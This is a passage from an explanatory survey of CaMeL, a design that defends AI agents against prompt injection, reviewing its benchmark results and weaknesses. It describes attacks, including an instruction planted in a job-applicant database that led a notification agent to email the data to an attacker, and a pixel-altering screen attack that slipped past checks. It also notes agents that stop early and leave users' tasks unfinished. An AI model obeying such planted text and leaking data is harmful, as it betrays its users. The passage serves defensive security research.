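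Results for single agents vary widely. *SecureClaw* (2026) reports a rerun on AgentDojo in which none of 629 attacks succeeded against CaMeL, but CaMeL completed only 29 of 97 harmless tasks. Progent, a tool that restricts an agent's permissions, completed 59 and let at least 20 attacks through. In CaMeL's published results, reproduced in *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (2026), it completed 1.4% of travel tasks with Gemini 2.5 Pro and 74.3% with OpenAI's o4-mini. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) reports that CaMeL also uses nearly three times as many tokens as an undefended agent on a typical AgentDojo task.

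A low attack success rate can come partly from agents that stop early. In *MetaPermit*'s (2026) tests, CaMeL blocked the attack but left the user's task unfinished in 5,581 cases. In 4,706 of these, the agent had made at most two tool calls, so it may never have reached the point where the attack could work. These results are therefore weak evidence of how well CaMeL protects an assistant that finishes its work, though CaMeL's guarantee about added steps doesn't depend on them.

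The guarantee can also fail when agents pass text to each other. Peters-Gill and colleagues planted an instruction in a database of job applicants. The coordinating agent put a summary of the database into its message to a notification agent. The notification agent treated the whole message as its user's request and emailed the data to the attacker. All the attacks that still succeeded on their version of AgentDojo worked this way. When the team sent untrusted data through a separate channel, no attacks succeeded, and the success rate on the professional tasks fell by another 3.2 points.

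CaMeL's policies check one action at a time, so they can't easily express a rule about the whole job, such as requiring the agent to close every security ticket it opens. *CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) adds a check of the complete program before it runs, which can enforce such rules.

Some requests can't be planned in advance. If the employee tells the assistant to do whatever today's emails require, the planning model can't write the steps without reading the emails. The design also trusts the user's request, so it wouldn't have helped the Anthropic employee who ran a prompt from an email. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) lists this trust as a gap and suggests filtering the request as well, which means relying on a guard again.

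False information can also mislead the quarantined model without changing the plan. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) applied the design to agents that operate a screen and had two models check for manipulated content. An attack that altered the screen's pixels got past these checks, even with settings that accepted many false alarms.
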